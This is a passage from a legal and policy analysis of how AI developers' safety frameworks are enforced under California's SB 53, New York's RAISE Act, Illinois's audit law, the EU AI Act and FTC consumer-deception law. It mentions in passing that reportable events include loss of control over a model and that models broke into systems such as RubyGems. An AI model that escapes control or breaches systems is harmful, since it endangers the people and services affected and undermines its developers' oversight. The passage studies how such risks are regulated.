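Naming a decision-maker in a framework also creates legal risk. If the framework requires a committee to approve each release, and the company releases a model without that approval, the attorney general has a simple case. A company whose framework names no decision-maker can't violate such a requirement, so SB 53 gives companies a modest reason not to specify who approves releases.

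### How the bill narrowed in 2025

SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to adopt reasonable safeguards, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have banned them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose report in June 2025 emphasized transparency. In July Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow that report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

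The committee approved the bill 10–0 in the summer, but the bill had changed considerably by September. According to the committee's September analysis, the changes were meant to "address opposition concerns".

| Subject | July 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the framework | Describes testing and safeguards "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
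| Duty to follow the framework | "Implement" | "Implement" and "comply with" |
| False statements | Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, with no exception | Good-faith exception, plus a new ban on false claims of compliance |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or injury, or if the harm is catastrophic |
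| Outside audits | Committee proposes annual audits from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | Not yet set; later $10 million | $1 million |

For a loosely written framework, the removal of "in specific detail" probably matters more than the cut in the maximum penalty. A larger fine doesn't help the attorney general prove that a company broke a promise with no clear meaning. Under the July wording, the vagueness itself might have been a violation, because the framework had to be specific.

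The final text is stronger in two places. It makes the duty to comply explicit, and it prohibits false claims of compliance.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes, so these positions may not reflect the final text.

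Critics of AI regulation argued that the evidence of danger was too limited and that early rules could stifle innovation. Wiener replied that the bill would show that safety and success were compatible. After Newsom signed it, other critics said the law did too little. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. Newsom conceded that it "does a little, not enough", as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* was sympathetic to the law but raised the concern that companies would treat the quarterly summaries as a formality.

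OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after it became law. In August 2026 the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered that summer's breach. Newsom's office responded that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

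### How much could a violation cost?

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in a November 2026 securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would equal just under eight minutes of revenue, and the earlier $10 million maximum would have equaled about 78 minutes. The attorney general would have to win the maximum for about 185 separate violations to take one day's revenue.

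The total therefore depends on what counts as one violation, and SB 53 has no rule for this. For example, a company's framework might require it to monitor its internal use of dangerous models, and the company might run two such models for 30 days without monitoring either. The attorney general could count the decision not to monitor as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or count each model separately, with a maximum of $2 million. If each day counted as a separate violation for each model, the maximum would be $60 million, which is still less than eight hours of Anthropic's sales.

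The law's wording gives more guidance on how to count some violations than others. It penalizes a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests one violation per false statement, however many people read it. For failures to comply, it refers only to the framework as a whole. A company could argue that several lapses during one release are a single failure, and the attorney general could answer that each requirement is a separate duty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes what constitutes a violation as legally unclear, and no court has since settled the question.

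If courts count a separate violation for each requirement a company breaks, vague frameworks will be cheaper to break as well as harder to enforce. A company that promises ten specific safeguards and skips them all could face ten penalties, while a company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards and adopts none might face one.

The law also has no scale for severity. A judge would have to decide how to compare a late report with a skipped safeguard on a model that could help build a weapon. New York's similar law allows larger penalties for repeat offenses, up to $3 million, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

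### Who can sue, and who pays

Only California's attorney general can sue for an SB 53 penalty, not customers, competitors, shareholders or local prosecutors. The restriction covers only this penalty, so its terms don't stop people from suing under other laws. Four advocacy groups did this in November 2026, when they asked a court for an injunction against five AI developers in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

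Section 22757.15 penalizes the developer and creates no penalty for its directors, officers or employees. A chief executive who makes a false statement on the company's behalf therefore exposes the company to a penalty but owes no SB 53 penalty personally. The attorney general can penalize the company without identifying the person responsible.

SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The attorney general would need another law to seek a court order requiring better safeguards or stopping a dangerous practice.

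By early December 2026 the attorney general had apparently not sought an SB 53 penalty from any company. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, came closest. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and the state's public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 for each UCL violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At that rate, it would need 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the UCL and nuisance claims also let the state ask for court orders, which may matter more to it than the money.

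An SB 53 case could still follow. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the attorney general's office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

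## Do the laws of New York, Illinois and the European Union go further?

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, often word for word, but each added a requirement that makes vague frameworks riskier. New York requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", and Illinois requires yearly outside audits. The European Union's AI Act differs more. It imposes safety duties regardless of what a company has promised and allows fines of more than a billion dollars for the largest developers. None of the three laws provides for fining a company's executives or directors.

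| | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2027 | Registration in January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | Duties in August 2025; fines in August 2026 |
| Duty to follow own framework | Yes | Yes | Only for companies that signed the Code, but the Act's own duties bind all |
| Penalty for false statements | Yes, with a good-faith exception | Yes, with a good-faith exception | Yes, for answers to the Commission's information requests |
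| Duty to identify responsible people | Three contacts, known only to the state | Three contacts; auditors also assess who is responsible | Signatories assign responsibility at several levels |
| Enforcer | Attorney general; a financial-services office handles registration | Attorney general; the emergency management agency handles registration | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
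| Fines for executives | None | None | None |

### New York requires detail

The New York Legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that was tougher than the final law. It would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with agreed changes that brought it closer to SB 53, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

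The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* penalizes the same four acts as SB 53, including a large frontier developer's failure to comply with its own framework. It also has the same exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. California's legislators removed a similar phrase from their bill. Under New York's wording, the state's attorney general could argue that a framework promising only "appropriate" safeguards does not comply, and seek a penalty without proving that the company broke any promise. New York's act does not define "in detail", so a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

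This wording may also affect California. A company could write a separate framework for each state, but publishing one that satisfies New York would be simpler. If the company also used that document as its California framework, any specific promises in it would be enforceable under SB 53 too.

New York's higher penalty for later violations could also raise the total in a single case. If a company skipped ten safeguards that its framework required, and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $28 million, compared with $10 million in California. This assumes that violations after the first in a single case count as "subsequent" ones, which the act leaves unclear.

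New York also gives companies less time to report a critical safety incident. They have 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it has, while California allows 15 days. But New York defines these incidents almost as narrowly as California does, so the shorter deadline would not necessarily have brought the Hugging Face breach to the state's attention.

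A large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. If it is privately held, it must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. It must also name three people, who could be junior lawyers, to receive official inquiries. The state keeps their contact information off its public list. The act doesn't require the company to disclose who approved a model's release.

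A new office in the Department of Financial Services collects these statements and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file one or correct a false one. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It might use these powers to ask for more information about decision paths, although a company could object that the Legislature asked only for "internal governance practices".

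Attorney General Letitia James, who enforces the larger penalties, announced an AI unit in November 2026. The unit is part of the Economic Justice Division and will also work on scams, privacy and online safety (James, 2026, *Here's What My Office Did This Week*). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by then.

### Illinois adds an auditor

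The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act uses California's looser wording for frameworks ("approaches") and New York's penalties, and it makes failing to have an audit separately punishable.

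From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's main section. That section includes the duty to follow the framework, the rules on transparency reports and the ban on false statements, so the auditor must examine both the company's conduct and its claims about that conduct.

A regulator who has only the published framework can check whether it covers the ten subjects, but not whether the company follows it. For example, a framework might require a safety committee to review test results before each release. An auditor could compare the dates on the test results, the committee's minutes and the release approval, and find that the committee met a day after the model was released. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a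 company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

An audit would also have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI relied on its framework's "intended" meaning. An auditor with access to drafts, messages and the Safety Advisory Group's records could have checked whether OpenAI held that interpretation before the release or adopted it afterward. But only a court could have ruled authoritatively on what the disputed line meant.

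The audit report must cover the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to requiring a check on who is in charge. A company can expect the auditor to report it if nobody has this responsibility or if its safety chief has no power to delay a launch. But the act doesn't expressly require the company to appoint anyone, and the person who implements a framework may not be the one who approves releases.

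Auditors can see unredacted documents, although the company may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditors' report within 30 days of receiving it, and send that version to the state. The act doesn't routinely entitle the attorney general to the full report, so the state may have to use its ordinary investigative powers to get it.

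Companies choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has an incentive to be agreeable. The act forbids companies and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bars payments that depend on the audit's result, but it doesn't remove that incentive. The standard is also lenient, since the auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" and describes only material deviations.

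Critics raised other objections while the bill was pending. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbor from being an auditor, according to the newspaper publisher CNHI. Legislators then added requirements for technical competence. A representative of TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". That objection has some merit when the framework is vague. An auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test, but will struggle to judge whether its safeguards were "appropriate" and may simply defer to the company.

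SB 315 also creates a record of what a company's leaders knew. Large frontier developers must let safety staff report dangers and violations anonymously, and must share these reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. They may withhold a report from an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. The act doesn't penalize a director who ignores a report, but a director who was sent one couldn't plausibly claim ignorance.

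### Europe regulates the risk as well as the promise

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for models to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning widely capable models that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the three American states, so the Act covers more models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that disagreements over such definitions can look small but have often obstructed legislation.

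Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by simulating attacks, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. These duties don't depend on a safety framework, so a company that promises less still has to mitigate the risk in Europe, even though it has less to comply with in California. But the duty to mitigate is broad and leaves room for argument about how much is enough.

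The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. In the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to write a framework, implement it and give the Commission an unredacted copy. They must define measurable risk tiers and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. These requirements limit vagueness, but companies still choose the tiers and judge the risks themselves.

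The chapter is much more specific than the American laws about who does what. It distinguishes four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages systemic risk
- managing the risks themselves
- supporting and monitoring that work
- providing assurance that it is adequate

Signatories must divide these responsibilities among the board or another independent body, the executives, the operational teams and any internal or external auditors. The Code presumes that the division is sufficient if a board committee oversees the risks, executives who run research or product development manage them, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the work. The monitoring executive may not also run the businesses that create the risk.

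That arrangement identifies offices rather than named individuals, but it would leave little doubt about which office was responsible for a failure. The public section on responsibility in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is much less specific, naming only corporate bodies. The Code lets companies publish only summaries, so OpenAI may have given the Commission more detail.

Signatories must also send the Commission a report on each model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. European officials can therefore learn how a company made its decision without waiting for a lawsuit. California's legislators considered a similar requirement for dangerous releases but dropped it.

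OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act's duties still apply to Meta.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market, whereas California can seek only monetary penalties under SB 53.

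The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty under SB 53. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Breaking a promise in the Code could be strong evidence of an infringement of the Act, but it is not automatically an infringement. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

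The EU law on AI models is narrower on false statements. The Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request, but unlike the American laws, the Act does not ban misleading the public about catastrophic risk. General consumer law may cover some misleading statements to the public.

Incident reporting has been a weak point too. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so it is unclear whether a break-in by a model counts if it does limited damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI had not reported an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI also had not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal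 in June. The institute thinks uncertainty about what must be reported may be part of the reason.

### The federal effort to displace state laws

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The order did not repeal any state law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that the president has no authority to repeal state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

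The White House followed in March with a proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which needs legislation. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that existing federal law preempts some state AI laws. Even ICLE, a law and economics research center that favors uniform national rules, found this unconvincing. It knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act.

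Pressure can still lead a state to weaken its law. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, which covered different subjects from SB 53, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge had ruled. The Illinois legislature, by contrast, passed SB 315 almost unanimously, and the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat by saying that Illinois is "pretty independent", as Fortune (2026) reported.

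Congress could preempt state laws, which the order could not do. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

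Those three subjects cover most of what the state laws require. The word "new" leaves open to dispute whether the bar would reach existing laws. If it did, California and New York could no longer require frameworks from companies, and Illinois could no longer require audits. Penalties for breaking a framework would then have little effect, because no state could require a company to have one. The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses in general, so attorneys general could still sue over deception or public nuisance. But they would find it harder to use California's ban on "unlawful" business practices, because they could no longer cite a violation of SB 53 as the unlawful act.

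This outcome has become less likely. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Under that proposal, Illinois's audits would probably survive unless Congress adopted something stricter. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, a state requires more detailed frameworks but a federal law imposes larger fines.

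## When is a broken safety promise consumer deception?

Even if Congress overrode the state AI laws, AI companies would still have to obey ordinary consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. These laws apply to a promise wherever a company makes it. So a developer that publishes a thin framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps its detailed promises in a voluntary policy still risks a deception suit over that policy.

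But a broken promise is not always deceptive. In a policy statement that still guides its cases, the FTC (1983) set out three requirements for deception. The company must have said, omitted or done something that is likely to mislead consumers. Those consumers must be acting reasonably. And the point must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

### A statement to consumers

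Companies write safety frameworks largely for governments, researchers and critics, but cases about privacy policies suggest that a developer would have a weak defense if it argued that it wasn't addressing consumers. Few people read privacy policies, yet the FTC has brought hundreds of cases over them, according to the law-firm commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023). The commentary, published four days after seven companies made safety commitments at the White House, argued that the FTC could enforce those too, because the agency can act on promises made in blog posts and public forums. It also noted that most privacy cases settle, so judges have tested the theory less often than the number of cases suggests.

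In two of these cases, the FTC alleged that GoodRx, which offers prescription discounts, and BetterHelp, which offers online counseling, had promised to keep people's information confidential and then disclosed it for targeted advertising. The agency later cited both cases in a warning to companies that sell access to AI models. It told them to honor their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported.

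In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misrepresented its privacy practices to users of Apple's Safari browser. The FTC also challenged Google's claim that it followed an advertising industry code, which was voluntary, as many safety policies are. Because Google settled, no court decided whether it had deceived anyone. The FTC generally can't seek a civil penalty for a first act of deception, but it could seek one for violating a 2011 order in which Google had agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices. A first case against an AI developer might therefore cost little, but any resulting order would make the developer's later safety claims much riskier.

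The FTC would still need a plausible account of how the promise reached customers. Most chatbot subscribers have never seen a table of risk thresholds, but they may have seen a launch announcement or news coverage that repeats the promise. A bank or hospital may have read the whole framework before buying. The FTC judges a statement aimed at a trained audience by what that audience would understand. This could help the developer, because a bank's security staff would be more likely than an ordinary subscriber to notice the framework's exceptions.

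### A broken promise or a false one

An environmental group sued Coca-Cola over its public goals, such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025. The trial judge dismissed the suit, partly because the statements were aspirational, but the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024). It held that a goal can mislead because reasonable consumers may assume that the company is taking steps that could achieve it, or at least intends to. The court gave the example of a husband who promises to do what it takes to lose weight but never means to change how he eats or exercises.

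The court also held that missing a goal would not be enough to show misrepresentation. Earth Island could proceed because it alleged that Coca-Cola had never taken serious steps toward its goals. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true.

By this reasoning, a developer that promised a safeguard, worked on it and then abandoned it under pressure from a competitor broke its promise but may not have deceived anyone by making it. A developer that never assigned anyone to build the safeguard is much more vulnerable to a deception claim.

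The FTC's statement is somewhat tougher on broken promises. It lists "failure to perform promised services" among deceptive practices and cites sellers that did not honor their money-back guarantees. Many promises in safety frameworks resemble a guarantee more than a distant goal, because they describe a rule the company applies whenever it releases a model. If a developer stops following the rule but leaves it on its website, readers will reasonably think it still applies. The developer is then arguably misdescribing its current practice, whatever it intended when it wrote the rule. No court seems to have applied this argument to a safety framework.

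The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. The lawyer Bilal Sayyed, who otherwise criticizes the agency's recent approach to AI, calls this well settled in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reached the same conclusion about D.C. law in the Coca-Cola case. These laws are meant to let people choose products based on accurate information, and an honest mistake can distort that choice as much as a lie can. The FTC also doesn't have to find a consumer who was actually fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comment to the agency.

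Section 5 has no general exception like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith. It therefore usually doesn't matter who approved a statement or what they knew, and leaving the decision-maker unnamed helps the company much less. (Claims against individual executives follow different rules.) The company's intentions still matter in one kind of case, where the only false thing about a promise is that the company never planned to keep it. The plaintiff then needs evidence of what the company planned, which can be hard to find if records are missing.

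### Would safety change what people buy?

The FTC usually presumes that an express claim is material, on the theory that companies advertise what they think customers care about. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety. In a case about Firestone tires, it called safety "an issue of great significance to consumers". A company can offer evidence against these presumptions.

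A good survey showing that many subscribers would avoid a developer that skipped its safety tests could be enough to show that safety promises matter to customers. The developer could argue that customers choose a chatbot for its price and abilities and don't think about safeguards against bioweapons, which mostly protect strangers, whereas a bad tire endangers the person who buys it. But plastic waste also mostly harms people other than the buyer of the drink. Earth Island cited a survey in which 47% of consumers wanted to deal with environmentally conscious retailers, and the court accepted such evidence as sufficient at that stage. The FTC also doesn't ask whether a preference is objectively justified.

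Some safety promises would be easier than others to connect to a customer's decision to buy. A company that lets a model operate its computers has an obvious reason to care whether the developer tested the model for sabotage. It has less reason to care about safeguards that apply only to the developer's internal use, which were the subject of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Another obstacle, according to Sayyed, is that the FTC is more cautious about bringing cases over products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a dishonest seller would lose repeat business. Sayyed thinks many AI services fit this description, but acknowledges that some outputs are hard to judge. The argument works better for a chatbot's writing than for its safeguards, because a customer can see that an essay is bad but can't tell from ordinary use whether the developer tested whether the model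 could help with biological weapons.

### Ambiguity and puffery

Ambiguous wording is riskier under section 5 than under SB 53. If a claim has several reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one. That meaning need only mislead "a significant minority of reasonable consumers".

The FTC could accept that OpenAI's reading of its framework was reasonable and still find that the text misled readers who took it to require the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's admission that the framework was ambiguous about those safeguards could therefore count against the company, although the same ambiguity would help it show good faith under SB 53.

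The FTC would need to show that customers, not only watchdog groups, understood the text that way. It once dismissed a complaint against a company that sold unmarked craft products in Alaska because FTC lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The FTC would also have to show that the safeguards mattered to customers.

A company accused of deception can argue that its claim was puffery, meaning that it was so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it. A diner's claim to serve the world's best coffee is an example. The FTC generally ignores such claims, but courts disagree about how far the defense extends. In 2022 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit overturned a jury verdict against a bakery that advertised its goods as "local" in Utah although it made them in other states. The court reasoned that nobody could prove the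 word true or false.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals firmly rejected that reasoning when Coca-Cola relied on it. "Local" has a range of meanings, the court observed, but that range has limits. It held that businesses can't avoid liability "simply by avoiding concrete claims" and that whether a statement is puffery is usually a question for a jury. The court also noted that companies work hard to seem environmentally friendly, which suggests that even their vague assurances influence buyers. (Puffery has its own history in suits by investors.)

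Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. The same opinion discusses an earlier case about the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." Judges considered the slogan puffery on its own, but potentially misleading alongside specific comparisons with Pizza Hut's dough and sauce. An AI developer's safety slogan could similarly take on a more definite meaning if the developer published it beside a list of tests and thresholds.

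Many promises in safety frameworks fall between slogans and precise rules. When OpenAI says that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it is giving an opinion, and the FTC usually does not challenge honest opinions if consumers understand their limits. But the agency can act if the speaker doesn't believe the opinion or misrepresents its basis, and it generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact. A developer has expert knowledge of its own models. If its testers reported that a safeguard did not work, the developer could be liable for calling the safeguard sufficient, even if it never defined the word.

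An exception in an appendix may not protect a company. The FTC considers the overall impression a company gives, and accurate details in the text don't always correct a misleading headline. If a chief executive repeatedly promises never to release a dangerous model, the company can't count on a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards when a competitor does.

### Three promises and one release

Suppose a model exceeds its developer's risk threshold X, and the developer releases it without safeguard Y. Whether the developer has deceived consumers depends partly on which of three sentences it had published beforehand.

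The first statement, "We take safety seriously," is probably puffery, because customers learn nothing from it about what the developer does. A lawsuit over this sentence alone would probably fail before trial. The case would be stronger if the developer had done no safety testing, or had put the sentence next to a description of tests it never ran.

The second is "We are working to give our most capable models strong safeguards before release." This resembles Coca-Cola's goals. Releasing one model without strong safeguards doesn't make the sentence false, since the developer may have tried and failed to build them. But if nobody was working on them, the sentence was false. A court that followed the Coca-Cola decision would probably send the question to a jury, while one that followed the bakery decision might dismiss the claim because "strong" has no fixed meaning.

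The third is "We will not release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y." An outsider can compare this promise with the release. The developer could still argue that it meant to keep the promise and later changed its mind, or that the model never reached the threshold. The first argument is much weaker if the developer announced the model as compliant with its framework, because that is a false statement about the present. It is also weaker if the developer decided to drop the safeguard weeks before the release but left the promise online while it sold subscriptions.

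A developer could protect itself by publicly withdrawing the third sentence before the release. That might not satisfy customers who had already paid for a year because of the promise, but it would be a good defense against claims from anyone who subscribed later. A developer that published only the first sentence would have nothing to withdraw, so consumer law, like SB 53, tends to expose companies that make clear promises to liability.

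### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits business practices that are "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". The California Supreme Court explained in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc.* (2002) that each of these three categories, usually called prongs, is a separate ground for a suit.

Under the "unlawful" prong, a plaintiff can borrow a violation of almost any other law and treat it as unfair competition. If a developer violates SB 53 by not following its own framework, the attorney general can cite that violation in a UCL suit and ask for an injunction, which SB 53 doesn't provide. The court noted in *Kasky* that private plaintiffs could sometimes borrow a law even if it gave them no right to sue. But California voters restricted private UCL suits in 2004, so a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property. A subscriber who paid because of a false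 safety claim might qualify, but someone who is only afraid of a model would not.

The "fraudulent" prong is close to the FTC's test. A plaintiff has to show that members of the public are likely to be deceived, and even a literally true statement can violate it. The "unfair" prong covers conduct that no other law specifically prohibits. It is the hardest prong to avoid through careful wording, because a prosecutor can argue that releasing a dangerous model was unfair whatever the company had promised.

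California's false advertising law covers statements that the speaker knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were misleading. Any violation also violates the UCL and is a misdemeanor, so an executive's careless claim about a safeguard could in theory be a crime.

Under the UCL, private plaintiffs can generally obtain only injunctions and the return of money the company took from them. Public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. Suppose a developer makes the same false claim about a safeguard in 20 posts and reports, and 200,000 Californians subscribe while the claim is online. The maximum is $50,000 if the court counts each publication as a violation, but $500 million if it counts each subscriber. The SB 53 maximum for one false statement is $1 million, so the UCL penalty could be far lower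 or far higher. A judge could also set each UCL penalty well below $2,500.

Other states can bring similar cases without an AI safety law. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks while marketing ChatGPT (Vásquez, 2026). The Florida Attorney General brought the case partly under the state's deceptive-practices act. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026, partly under the UCL.

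### The free-speech defense

The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech, and it doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech at all. A developer might therefore argue that its safety framework contributes to public debate. Nike made a similar argument when Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued it under the UCL. Journalists and activists had accused Nike's suppliers of underpaying and abusing factory workers, and Nike had defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents. Kasky alleged that these statements were false.

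Two lower courts sided with Nike, but the state supreme court reversed them by 4 to 3. It considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message. Nike sold shoes, was addressing customers and people who might influence them, such as reporters, and was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. The court added that Nike "was in a position to readily verify" such claims, but it did not decide whether Nike's claims were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without ruling on the question, and the parties settled.

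A developer's claims about which tests it ran or which safeguards it installed resemble Nike's claims about wages, because they describe the company's own operations and the company can check them. But frameworks also contain forecasts and political arguments. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole AI industry, for example, are much closer to ordinary public debate, so a court would probably give them full protection. Forecasts of catastrophic risk are harder to classify, since even the developer can't easily verify them.

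The *Kasky* test also depends on why a company published the statement. A developer could argue that it wrote its official framework because SB 53 required one, not to promote sales. That argument would be less convincing for a voluntary policy, and weaker still for a launch announcement that advertises the model's safety. Coca-Cola also raised a First Amendment defense, which the District of Columbia court rejected.

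### What the FTC does now

The FTC has apparently never brought a case over an AI developer's safety framework. Its AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about products. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Evolv over claims about its AI weapons scanners. It also acted against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector for general use although, according to the FTC, it had trained the tool mainly on academic writing. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) also describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which allegedly misled small businesses about how much they would earn.

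Some safety claims would fit this pattern. If a developer advertised that its filters blocked 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, the FTC could ask for the evidence, as it did with Workado. The agency considers an objective claim deceptive if the seller has no reasonable basis for it. A promise that a committee will review each release is less similar to the claims in these cases.

In its 2024 complaint *In re OpenAI*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) urged the FTC to investigate OpenAI for unfair and deceptive practices. No public case seems to have followed.

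The agency has since narrowed its approach. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of enabling users to write fake reviews, and Rytr agreed to stop offering review-writing services. On December 22, 2025, the FTC set that order aside under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which had directed it to reconsider orders that burdened innovation. The FTC concluded that its complaint had not described a violation of section 5, because Rytr had not created any deceptive reviews itself and the complaint did not allege that it knew users would. The decision makes the FTC less likely to act against a developer because others might misuse its model, but it does not protect a developer that makes false claims about its own safeguards.

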